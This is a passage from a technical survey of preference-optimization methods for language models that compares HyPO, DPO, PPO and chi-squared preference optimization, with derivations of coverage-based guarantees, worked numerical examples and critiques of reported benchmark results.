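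In a separate test, Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one and tracked the reverse KL on 300 validation examples. Across three seeds, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did. They take this as evidence that HyPO reduces overfitting. But the test measured only the quantity that HyPO penalizes, so it shows that the penalty keeps working over longer training without showing that the summaries were better.

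### Chat results

For general chat, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons with AI-generated ratings. Because compute was limited, they trained only the last four layers. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score, on a 10-point scale, answers to an opening question and a follow-up.

| | Original model | DPO | HyPO |
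|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 8.31 | 8.08 | 8.43 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.89 | 7.41 | 7.75 |
| MT-Bench, average | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO beat both DPO and the original model. On MT-Bench, DPO scored below the original model, and HyPO only matched the original. The average over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed: 65.1 for the original model, 65.3 for DPO and 65.5 for HyPO. These scores include no measure of variation between runs.

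The chat comparison is also confounded because HyPO's penalty included an extra length term of 0.02 per token, which DPO's loss did not have. For a 500-token answer, this adds 10 to the log density ratio. HyPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on the length-adjusted measure and 1.3 on the raw one, as one would expect if the length term helped. Without a run that omits this term, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the KL penalty.

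### Why HyPO stayed below PPO

PPO had higher win rates than HyPO at both model sizes. For the larger model, win rates are hard to compare across papers, since the DPO baseline in *REBEL* scored 53.7%, above HyPO's 50.5%. Comparing each method with DPO in its own study is more informative. HyPO gained 4.3 and 6.1 points over DPO, while PPO gained 9.0 and 13.7. By this rough measure, adding the KL penalty to DPO produced a little under half of PPO's improvement.

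If coverage and KL control explained the whole difference between DPO and RLHF, a DPO policy with the same reverse KL as PPO should do about as well as PPO. For the larger model, HyPO's reverse KL was still far above PPO's, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. That doesn't explain the gap for the smaller model, where HyPO had a slightly lower reverse KL than PPO but its win rate was 5.3 points lower. *REBEL*'s own DPO policy had almost the same reverse KL as PPO and a win rate 9 points lower.

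This result is consistent with the theorems, which give upper bounds on the shortfall in regularized value. Two methods with the same bound can perform differently, and GPT-4's judgments don't measure regularized value. Two policies with the same reverse KL can also distribute probability differently across responses. But the result is evidence against the idea that RLHF performs better only because it controls the reverse KL. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and they suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than an implicit one.

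Swamy and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that better regularization is the full explanation. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying near the reference policy isn't particularly useful.

In one of their own experiments, the supervised model wrote every response in the dataset and GPT-4o chose the winners, so the data came from the reference policy, as the theory assumes. Online DPO that sampled from the supervised model then did about as well as offline DPO, which isn't surprising, since it mostly relabeled the same kind of response with a reward model. But a round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced. Fresh samples ranked by the reward model were therefore useful once the policy had moved. HyPO uses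 fresh samples only to measure how far the policy has moved, so it can't learn from them which responses are better.

### Later uses of the idea

Like HyPO, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) uses stored comparisons to learn preferences and unlabeled samples to control the KL. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer's weights, tests which changes make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and moves the weights in the combined direction of those changes. It does this for pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the reference policy, usually after ordinary DPO training.

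The basic online version of the algorithm accepts a step only if the new policy's reverse KL is at most $\tau$. The paper proves that every accepted policy falls short of the best policy within this limit by at most $C_\tau\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C_\tau$ is the local coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in reward differences. HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty. Enforcing the limit itself assumes that one can compute the reverse KL exactly.

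The practical version drops this rule. It samples from the current policy instead of the proposed one, divides each log density ratio by the response's length, and takes smaller steps when the average is above a threshold. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't cover this procedure. Smaller steps slow the policy's drift but, unlike HyPO's penalty, never pull the policy back.

On three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, this adjustment raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2, 0.4 and 2.1 points over offline ComPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the gains were 0.6, 0.5 and 5.6 points. The smallest gains could be noise, because the comparison has only one figure per setting and repeated runs of offline ComPO on another model varied by about 0.9 points on the AlpacaEval measure. The results support using fresh samples to control step size, but without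 a HyPO baseline or measurements of reverse KL, the comparison doesn't establish whether a weaker form of KL control works as well as HyPO's.

Other researchers have tried to avoid fresh sampling. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) starts from a similar diagnosis, that the regularization in DPO and related methods weakens as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The paper describes online DPO, which needs a reward model as well as fresh samples, as too resource-intensive, and reweights stored responses instead. Reweighting can correct for responses that are too rare in the data, but it can't supply missing ones.

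Song and colleagues also mention work from around the same time that adds a forward KL penalty to DPO, using samples from the reference policy. This penalty does rise when probability leaves the covered responses. In the three-response example, moving from the optimal policy to the one that gives C 9.5% raises the forward KL by 0.1 but the reverse KL by about 4, because only the reverse KL grows with how improbable C was under the reference policy.

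### Other methods with similar names

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name HyPO for a different method, Hybrid-DPO, which is fully offline and has no extra KL term. DPO compares the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses with the reference policy's gap. When the reference policy favors the rejected response, its gap is negative, and Hybrid-DPO replaces it with zero.

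Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the reference gap is −3 and the policy's gap is −1. The policy still favors the wrong response, but DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 (with $\beta=1$) because the policy favors that response less than the reference policy does. Setting the reference gap to zero raises the weight to 0.73. With this change, they report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks. The change affects only pairs in the dataset, so responses outside the data can still gain probability, as they can under DPO.

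*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) uses "hybrid" to mean a mixture of data. The algorithm draws random batches from a combined dataset, so one batch can contain both stored preference pairs and new responses, which it scores by comparing them with known correct answers. It includes a KL penalty, but its new responses also carry rewards, unlike those in Song and colleagues' HyPO, which never receive a label or a reward. Bose and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HPO) collects new preference labels on sampled responses.

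## Replacing the KL penalty: chi-squared preference optimization

HyPO needs fresh samples to estimate its KL penalty, but chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) stays offline. It trains on the same stored comparisons as DPO but uses a different formula to turn a density ratio into an implicit reward. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proved that this change is enough for a guarantee under single-policy coverage.

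The guarantee is for raw reward, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$, not the regularized value. Huang and colleagues asked whether overoptimization happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because the usual methods use it badly. Their theorem supports the second explanation, at least when the data cover a good policy.

### A penalty that measures coverage

The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

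$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Under the reference policy, the density ratio has an average of 1, and its square has an average of $C^\pi$, the average form of the single-policy coefficient. Expanding the square therefore gives

$$C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

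A chi-squared penalty thus penalizes poor coverage. The KL penalty grows much more slowly as coverage worsens, because the reverse KL is at most $\log C^\pi$. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 100 samples, its reverse KL is 4.6 and its chi-squared divergence is 49.5. If the response has reference probability $10^{-20}$, the reverse KL is only 46, but the chi-squared divergence is $5\times10^{19}$.

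This coefficient limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes, so subtracting a penalty based on $C^\pi$ gives a cautious, or pessimistic, estimate of the policy's reward. It does so without estimating uncertainty separately for each response, which is the hard part of most pessimistic algorithms.

### From the penalty to a loss

Huang and colleagues derive χPO in the same way as DPO, starting from an objective with both penalties:

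$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For one prompt, the two penalties together equal $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, where $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$. The derivative of $f$ is $z+\log z$. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ to make the probabilities add to one, gives

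$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x),\qquad\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

DPO has the same formula with $\phi(z)=\log z$. As in DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels when we compare two responses. If $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected response, the loss is

$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(\rho^+)-\beta\phi(\rho^-)\big]\big)\Big].$$

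Here true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the clip limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$. True reward differences are never larger than $R$, so clipping doesn't affect a correct policy.

The extra $z$ has the most effect when a response becomes more likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, fitting the comparisons requires an implicit reward gap of 1, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. DPO then has to make the preferred response about 22,000 times more likely, compared with about 8.8 times for χPO. When a density ratio is far below one, the logarithm dominates, so χPO lets probabilities fall about as freely as DPO does.

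The exact optima differ in the same way. The density ratio is at most $1+R/\beta$ under the combined penalty and at most $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty alone. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, these limits are 101 and about $3\times10^{43}$.

### Why the logarithm stays

The statistical argument needs only the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is there because the derivation requires the optimal policy to give every response positive probability. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give low-reward responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward fails at those responses.

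For example, let $\beta=0.1$ and suppose one response has a reward of 0.5 and another has 0, so people prefer the first in 62% of comparisons. If the optimal policy gives the first a density ratio of 1.93 and the second 0, using $\phi(z)=z$ would imply a reward gap of only 0.193 and a preference rate of 55%, so maximum likelihood would not select the correct policy.

Adding $\log z$ prevents this, because $\log z$ falls to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that when $f$ is smooth for positive ratios and its derivative has a limit at zero, one can substitute the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model in this way if and only if that limit is minus infinity. For the chi-squared divergence alone, the limit is −1.

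Huang and colleagues prove essentially the same guarantee for $\phi(z)=z+\gamma\log z$ with any $0<\gamma\le 1$, so even a small logarithmic term is enough. The choice of $\gamma$ can still matter in practice because it changes which policies the class must contain and how large the implicit rewards become.

### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses and that the policy class contains the exact optimum of the combined objective for the true reward. It also assumes that implicit rewards for two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than $V$, for any policy in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, up to a constant factor,

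$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, the last two terms are no larger than the first, up to a constant.

The policy $\pi^*$ doesn't have to be optimal. If the data cover the best policy poorly but a slightly worse one well, χPO can still compete with the slightly worse one. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so the theorem also limits how much worse χPO can be than that policy.

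### How the penalty cancels the error

For the proof, let $d$ be the error in the implicit reward difference between two responses, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $d^2$ when both come from the reference policy. If the first response comes from another policy $\pi$ instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi,\;y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}|d|=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\,|d|\right]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}.$$

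The χPO policy maximizes its own implicit reward minus the two penalties, just as a DPO policy maximizes its own implicit reward minus the KL penalty. Comparing the objective's values at $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon}+\beta\big[D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*)\big]+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon}-\beta\big[D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi)\big],$$

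where all divergences are from the reference policy. The dangerous term is $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon}$, the kind of term for which the DPO proof needed global coverage. Here the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon}\le\frac{\beta C^{\hat\pi}}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

The chi-squared penalty on $\hat\pi$ is $\beta(C^{\hat\pi}-1)/2$, so it cancels the part that contains $C^{\hat\pi}$, apart from a leftover $\beta/2$. Since the reverse KL of $\pi^*$ is at most $C^{\pi^*}-1$, we get

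$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon}+\tfrac32\,\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

A KL penalty can't offset the error bound as the chi-squared penalty does. The policy in the earlier calculation, which gives 1% of its probability to a response with reference probability $e^{-1000}$, has a reverse KL of about 9.9 but a coefficient of about $10^{430}$. The error bound contains the square root of that coefficient, so subtracting $9.9\beta$ hardly offsets it.

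(Huang and colleagues' own proof assumes at one point that the reverse KL is never larger than the chi-squared divergence. The policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) is a counterexample, with values of 0.23 and 0.19. Using the correct inequality changes only a constant.)

The full proof also has to handle clipping, because the loss controls only the clipped reward differences. When clipping changes an implicit difference, that difference is wrong by at least $R$. Such cases must be rare on the data if the average squared error is small, and the bound $V$ limits the harm they cause elsewhere.

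The second term in the last bound is the bias from staying too close to the reference policy, and the third is the error from overoptimization. Suppose $C^{\pi^*}=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The best $\beta$ is then about 0.0033, which makes each term 0.015. A $\beta$ ten times too large raises the bias to 0.15, and one ten times too small raises the overoptimization term to 0.15.

### Four responses and a wrong reward model

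Huang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a prompt that has four possible responses, all with positive reference probability. Two are common, one of them safe and the other worthless. The other two are rare, each with reference probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response has the highest reward and the other has a reward of zero, but the reward class also contains a function that swaps their rewards.

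When $n=100$, 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and both reward functions fit the comparisons in those datasets equally well. Suppose training picks the wrong function. The table gives the exact optima for that function at $\beta=0.1$.

| | Safe | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Common, bad | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
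| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| DPO, or RLHF with a KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.00003 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| χPO | 0.93 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

No method can reliably find the rare good response without data about it. But always giving the safe response would earn 0.5, and the data cover that policy well, with a coefficient of 2. χPO comes close to 0.5, while DPO does worse than the reference policy.

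DPO and RLHF share a row because both return the KL-regularized optimum for the learned reward. The learned reward is already between 0 and 1, so the protection RLHF gets from a bounded reward model doesn't prevent this failure.

The sizes of the penalties explain the difference. DPO's policy has a reverse KL of 2.7, so the KL penalty is only 0.27, and the higher learned reward easily makes up for it. The chi-squared penalty on the same policy would be 3.5, more than any policy could gain in reward.

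The example also reproduces the fall in the probability of preferred responses. DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the safe one, which drops from 0.50 to 0.40. This happens because the reward class allows training to assign a high reward to a response outside the dataset. χPO raises the safe response's probability to 0.93.

### Whether a different beta rescues DPO

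A larger $\beta$ reduces the wrong reward's influence on DPO, but it also keeps more probability on the common bad response. In the example, DPO's highest reward is 0.42, at $\beta\approx0.22$, while χPO reaches 0.48, at $\beta\approx0.07$.

Huang and colleagues' claim that no choice of $\beta$ gives DPO comparable performance in this example is too strong when there is a single prompt. Their lower bound applies when $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, which is about 0.11 for 100 comparisons. From the formula for the optimum, DPO does best at $\beta=1/\log(n-1)$, where its shortfall is about $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate that the theorem gives for χPO.

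The proof for all values of $\beta$ needs a second prompt. There the safe response has a small reward, $\log2/(2\log n)$, and the other three have a reward of zero. DPO needs a small $\beta$ to notice such a small advantage, but a small $\beta$ leads to overoptimization on the first prompt. Whatever the value, DPO's shortfall is at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability. (Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss doesn't remove this lower bound.)

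χPO has a much smaller shortfall than DPO on large datasets. With a million comparisons and the wrong reward function, we calculate that DPO with the best $\beta$ has a shortfall of about 0.0057, averaged over the two prompts. χPO with $\beta=0.001$ has a shortfall of about 0.00006. The rare responses become rarer as $n$ grows, so this comparison applies to the hardest problem at each dataset size. On one fixed problem, we could eventually identify the right reward function with enough comparisons.

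### The bound on implicit rewards

χPO's guarantee still depends on the bound $V$, which covers responses that the dataset doesn't contain. The loss itself can't enforce it. Return to the three-response example with $\beta=1$, where C has a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ and the data contain only A and B. A policy with probabilities (0.581, 0.324, 0.095) has the correct χPO reward difference between A and B, so it has the same loss as the optimum. But its density ratio for C is about $10^{19}$. The theorem excludes this policy because its implicit reward for C is about $10^{19}$ too, far above any reasonable $V$.

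In a sense, the theorem still assumes the coverage it was meant to avoid, because every policy in the class must have density ratios of at most roughly $V/\beta$. Huang and colleagues reply that this loses nothing in principle, since the target policy satisfies such a limit and one could remove all policies that don't. Removing policies this way wouldn't help DPO much, because its target can have a density ratio of $e^{R/\beta}$. The theorem also gives a sharper bound than inserting $V/\beta$ into an all-policy guarantee would.

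Removing those policies from a neural network's policy class is much harder. Huang and colleagues say in their main discussion that developers can measure $V$ and control it by clipping, but they acknowledge in an appendix that enforcing the condition may require checking every pair of responses. Clipping the loss affects only pairs in the dataset. A class built from bounded reward functions satisfies the condition automatically, but a language model with freely adjustable weights does not.

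### Chi-squared RLHF

A separate reward model avoids the problem, because a developer can limit its output directly. In chi-squared RLHF, the first stage is the same as in ordinary RLHF. The second stage maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

With $\eta=0$, the fraction is the density ratio, and its average is $C^\pi$. A positive $\eta$ keeps the fraction below $1/\eta$, so a few responses with very large ratios can't dominate an estimate of the penalty. The theorem allows $\eta$ up to $\beta/(8R)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $R=1$, the largest allowed $\eta$ is 0.0125, which keeps the fraction below 80.

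The guarantee has the same three terms as χPO's, with $R$ in place of $V$, plus one term for the limited number of prompts in the second stage and another for imperfect optimization. The extra prompts need no preference labels, so collecting more of them is cheap. The method needs no logarithmic term because it never rewrites the reward in terms of a policy. But it is less simple than DPO because it needs a reward model and, normally, fresh samples. Huang and colleagues' language-model experiments cover only χPO.

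### How strong the guarantee is

The bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, so the required number of comparisons grows as $e^{4R}$. If rewards range from 0 to 5, $e^{4R}$ is about 500 million. Huang and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response almost always wins, it is hard to tell from the comparisons whether its lead in reward is large or very large.

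The theorem's constants are large even for rewards between 0 and 1. For a class of two policies, as in the four-response example, $V$ is at most 2. At 90% confidence, the first term in the detailed version of the theorem falls below 0.5 only after about 11 million comparisons. χPO's actual shortfall with 100 comparisons was 0.03, so the theorem is more useful for comparing rates than for choosing a dataset size.

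Single-policy coverage can also be hard to meet for long responses. Since the reverse KL is at most $\log C^\pi$, a policy with a reverse KL of 27 nats has a $C^\pi$ of at least $e^{27}$, or about 500 billion. PPO and HyPO both produced summarization policies with reverse KLs of 27 nats or more. With a dataset of ordinary size, Theorem 3.1 gives no useful guarantee of matching such a policy, although it may give one for a policy closer to the reference.

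The best value of $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is unknown. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ works for every comparison policy, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For a coefficient of 100, the bound is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the policy class comes from a class of reward functions, a single $\beta$ achieves the square-root dependence for all comparison policies, but they don't know how to find it from data.

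The Bradley–Terry assumption is necessary for a result of this kind. Without it, preferences can form cycles, and a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected error on at least one of the problems is 1/8 or more. The learner also needs data about the responses that could beat its policy. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO for this setting, which works if, for every policy, the data cover some policy that does nearly as well against it as possible.

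### Summarization results

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates and standard errors over three seeds.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
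| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the standard setup, with $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a smaller $\beta$, where overoptimization should be worst. χPO still overoptimizes, since its win rate at $\beta=0.05$ fell by 8.5 points between the first and fourth epochs. In the two-epoch runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO's rose and leveled off. χPO also had a much lower reverse KL.

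Using the same $\beta$ for both methods doesn't give them the same amount of regularization, because χPO adds a second penalty. DPO might have held up better with a larger $\beta$, but the values in the table only range from 0.005 to 0.05. The results therefore show that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that a well-tuned χPO model writes better summaries than a well-tuned DPO model.

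The experiments also used a modified version of the method, because large density ratios made training unstable. Huang and colleagues replaced $z+\log z$ with $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$ and searched over two values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. DPO had no corresponding settings to tune. Based on the reported settings, only the two-epoch run at $\beta=0.05$ appears to have used the full chi-squared penalty ($\alpha=1$). The other runs used $\alpha=1/4$, which gives a weaker penalty. Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee for the weaker penalty, with a slower rate, but don't write out the proof.

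The experiments also capped the logarithm of the first term at 20, so the term could reach about 500 million. But the theoretical limit on the density ratio is 21 when $\beta=0.05$ and rewards range from 0 to 1. The clipping mainly prevented numerical problems and didn't enforce the theorem's bound.

### Later tests

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested χPO on larger models. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured each trained model's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2. χPO reached 70.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82.8% with Mistral-7B. DPO with an added imitation term reached 69.7% and 72.4%, and their own ensemble method reached 76.1% and 87.2%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points.

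These results show that χPO can improve models of this size, but they don't test its guarantee. The UltraFeedback responses came from several other models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities a developer can't compute. χPO's loss uses the reference policy in its density ratios, so with these responses its penalty doesn't measure how well the data cover the trained policy. Barla and colleagues expect χPO to compare better when the responses come from the reference policy. They also reported each method at its best epoch. This hides any later decline, and χPO's main advantage in the summarization experiment was that it resisted such a decline.

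*SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to protect the privacy of preference labels and tolerate corrupted ones. It uses χPO rather than DPO because of χPO's single-policy guarantee.

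## When covering only the optimal policy is enough for KL-regularized RLHF

χPO manages with single-policy coverage by changing the penalty, and its guarantee is for raw reward. Other recent results keep the reverse KL penalty and count it in the score, so they judge a policy by its regularized value. They bear directly on Song and colleagues' conjecture that single-policy coverage can't give plain RLHF a meaningful guarantee. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a pessimistic version of RLHF. Wu and colleagues prove one for plain RLHF, which optimizes the fitted reward as it stands, but their bound grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Both assume that true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1.

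### Why the error enters squared

In most of the bounds so far, the shortfall is proportional to the square root of the average squared reward error. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as many comparisons. The regularized value permits something better. If $\hat\pi$ is the exact optimum for a learned reward $\hat r$, the algebra that gave us the formula for the optimum also gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

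The two policies reweight the reference policy by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and $e^{r^*/\beta}$, so the log of their ratio is $\Delta/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$ is the reward error. The KL divergence between two similar distributions is about half the variance of that log ratio. The shortfall is $\beta$ times this divergence, or about $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)/(2\beta)$. Halving every reward error therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

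For errors of any size, both papers use an inequality from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big].$$

Here $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for the mixed reward $\gamma\hat r+(1-\gamma)r^*$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The average squared error on the data shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons. If the average squared error under $\pi_\gamma$ shrinks at the same rate, reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the target shortfall, not the in-distribution error.) But $\pi_\gamma$ depends on the learned reward, so nobody knows in advance which responses it will make likely.

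### How pessimism removes the unknown policy

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm fits the reward, subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are less informative, and returns the KL-regularized optimum for the result. With high probability the reduced reward is never above the true one, so $\Delta\le0$ everywhere. As $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1, the average of $\Delta^2$ under $\pi_\gamma$ then changes at the rate

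$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(\Delta^2,\Delta\big)\le0.$$

The covariance can't be positive, because $\Delta^2$ is largest where $\Delta$ is lowest. The average is therefore largest at $\gamma=0$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the true optimum $\pi^*$, so the bound depends only on the error under $\pi^*$.

Overestimating a response's reward can do much more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose $\beta=0.05$, every response has a true reward of 0.5, and the learned reward is wrong only for one response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. If its learned reward is 1, RLHF gives that response 69% of the time and falls 0.29 short of the optimum. If its learned reward is 0, RLHF almost never gives it, and the shortfall is 0.000005. The in-distribution error is 0.000025 in both cases.

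The size of the penalty depends on how well the data pin down the reward of each response:

$$D^2(x,y)=\max_{g,h}\frac{\big(g(x,y)-h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the reward class. This is large when two candidate reward functions can agree on the data and still disagree about $y$. For linear rewards it is the squared norm that measures feature coverage. Let $D^2_{\pi^*}$ be its average under the optimal policy, and let $\mathcal N$ be the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 2.10 says that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, the algorithm reaches a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with

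$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2_{\pi^*}\,\log\mathcal N}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The main theorem uses noisy numerical rewards. A version for comparisons has the same form, with a definition of $D^2$ that allows for the undetermined constant in the reward. (As printed, that definition lets the constant differ from response to response, which would make every penalty zero. The argument needs one constant per prompt. The theorem also offers the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$ as an alternative to $D^2_{\pi^*}$, but the written proof reaches only the $D^2$ form.)

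### Why coverage must multiply the bound

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid depending on the coverage of $\pi^*$. Let $C$ be a limit on the optimal policy's largest density ratio, between 2 and $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, with $\beta$ below about 0.36. For small enough $\varepsilon$, every algorithm needs at least a constant times

$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)C\,\log\mathcal N$$

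samples on some problem of this kind. With a fixed dataset, coverage therefore can't be a separate added cost. It multiplies the number of samples that the target accuracy already requires.

The hard problems have two responses per prompt. The rare response has reference probability $1/C$ and a reward of $0.5+\delta$ or $0.5-\delta$. The common response has a reward just low enough that the optimal policy would choose each response half the time at $\delta=0$. With $\beta=0.1$, $C=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the common response has a reward of 0.28, and the optimal policy gives the rare response 62% of the time if $\delta$ is added and 38% if it is subtracted. A learner that can't tell which case it is in, and splits evenly, falls about 0.003 short of the optimum. Telling the cases apart takes on the order of $1/\delta^2=400$ observations of the rare response, which requires about 4,000 samples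 because it appears in one in ten.

The upper and lower bounds use measures of coverage that can differ greatly. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, $D^2(x,y)$ is one over the probability of that prompt and response in the data. Its average under $\pi^*$ is the sum of the optimal policy's density ratios over every prompt and response. For 53-token answers, that sum is at least $10^{249}e^{-1/\beta}$, or about $10^{240}$ at $\beta=0.05$, even if no single ratio is large. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee is therefore useful for language models only if rewards generalize across responses. They suggest heuristic approximations of $D^2$ for neural networks, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

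### Plain RLHF and the exponential factor

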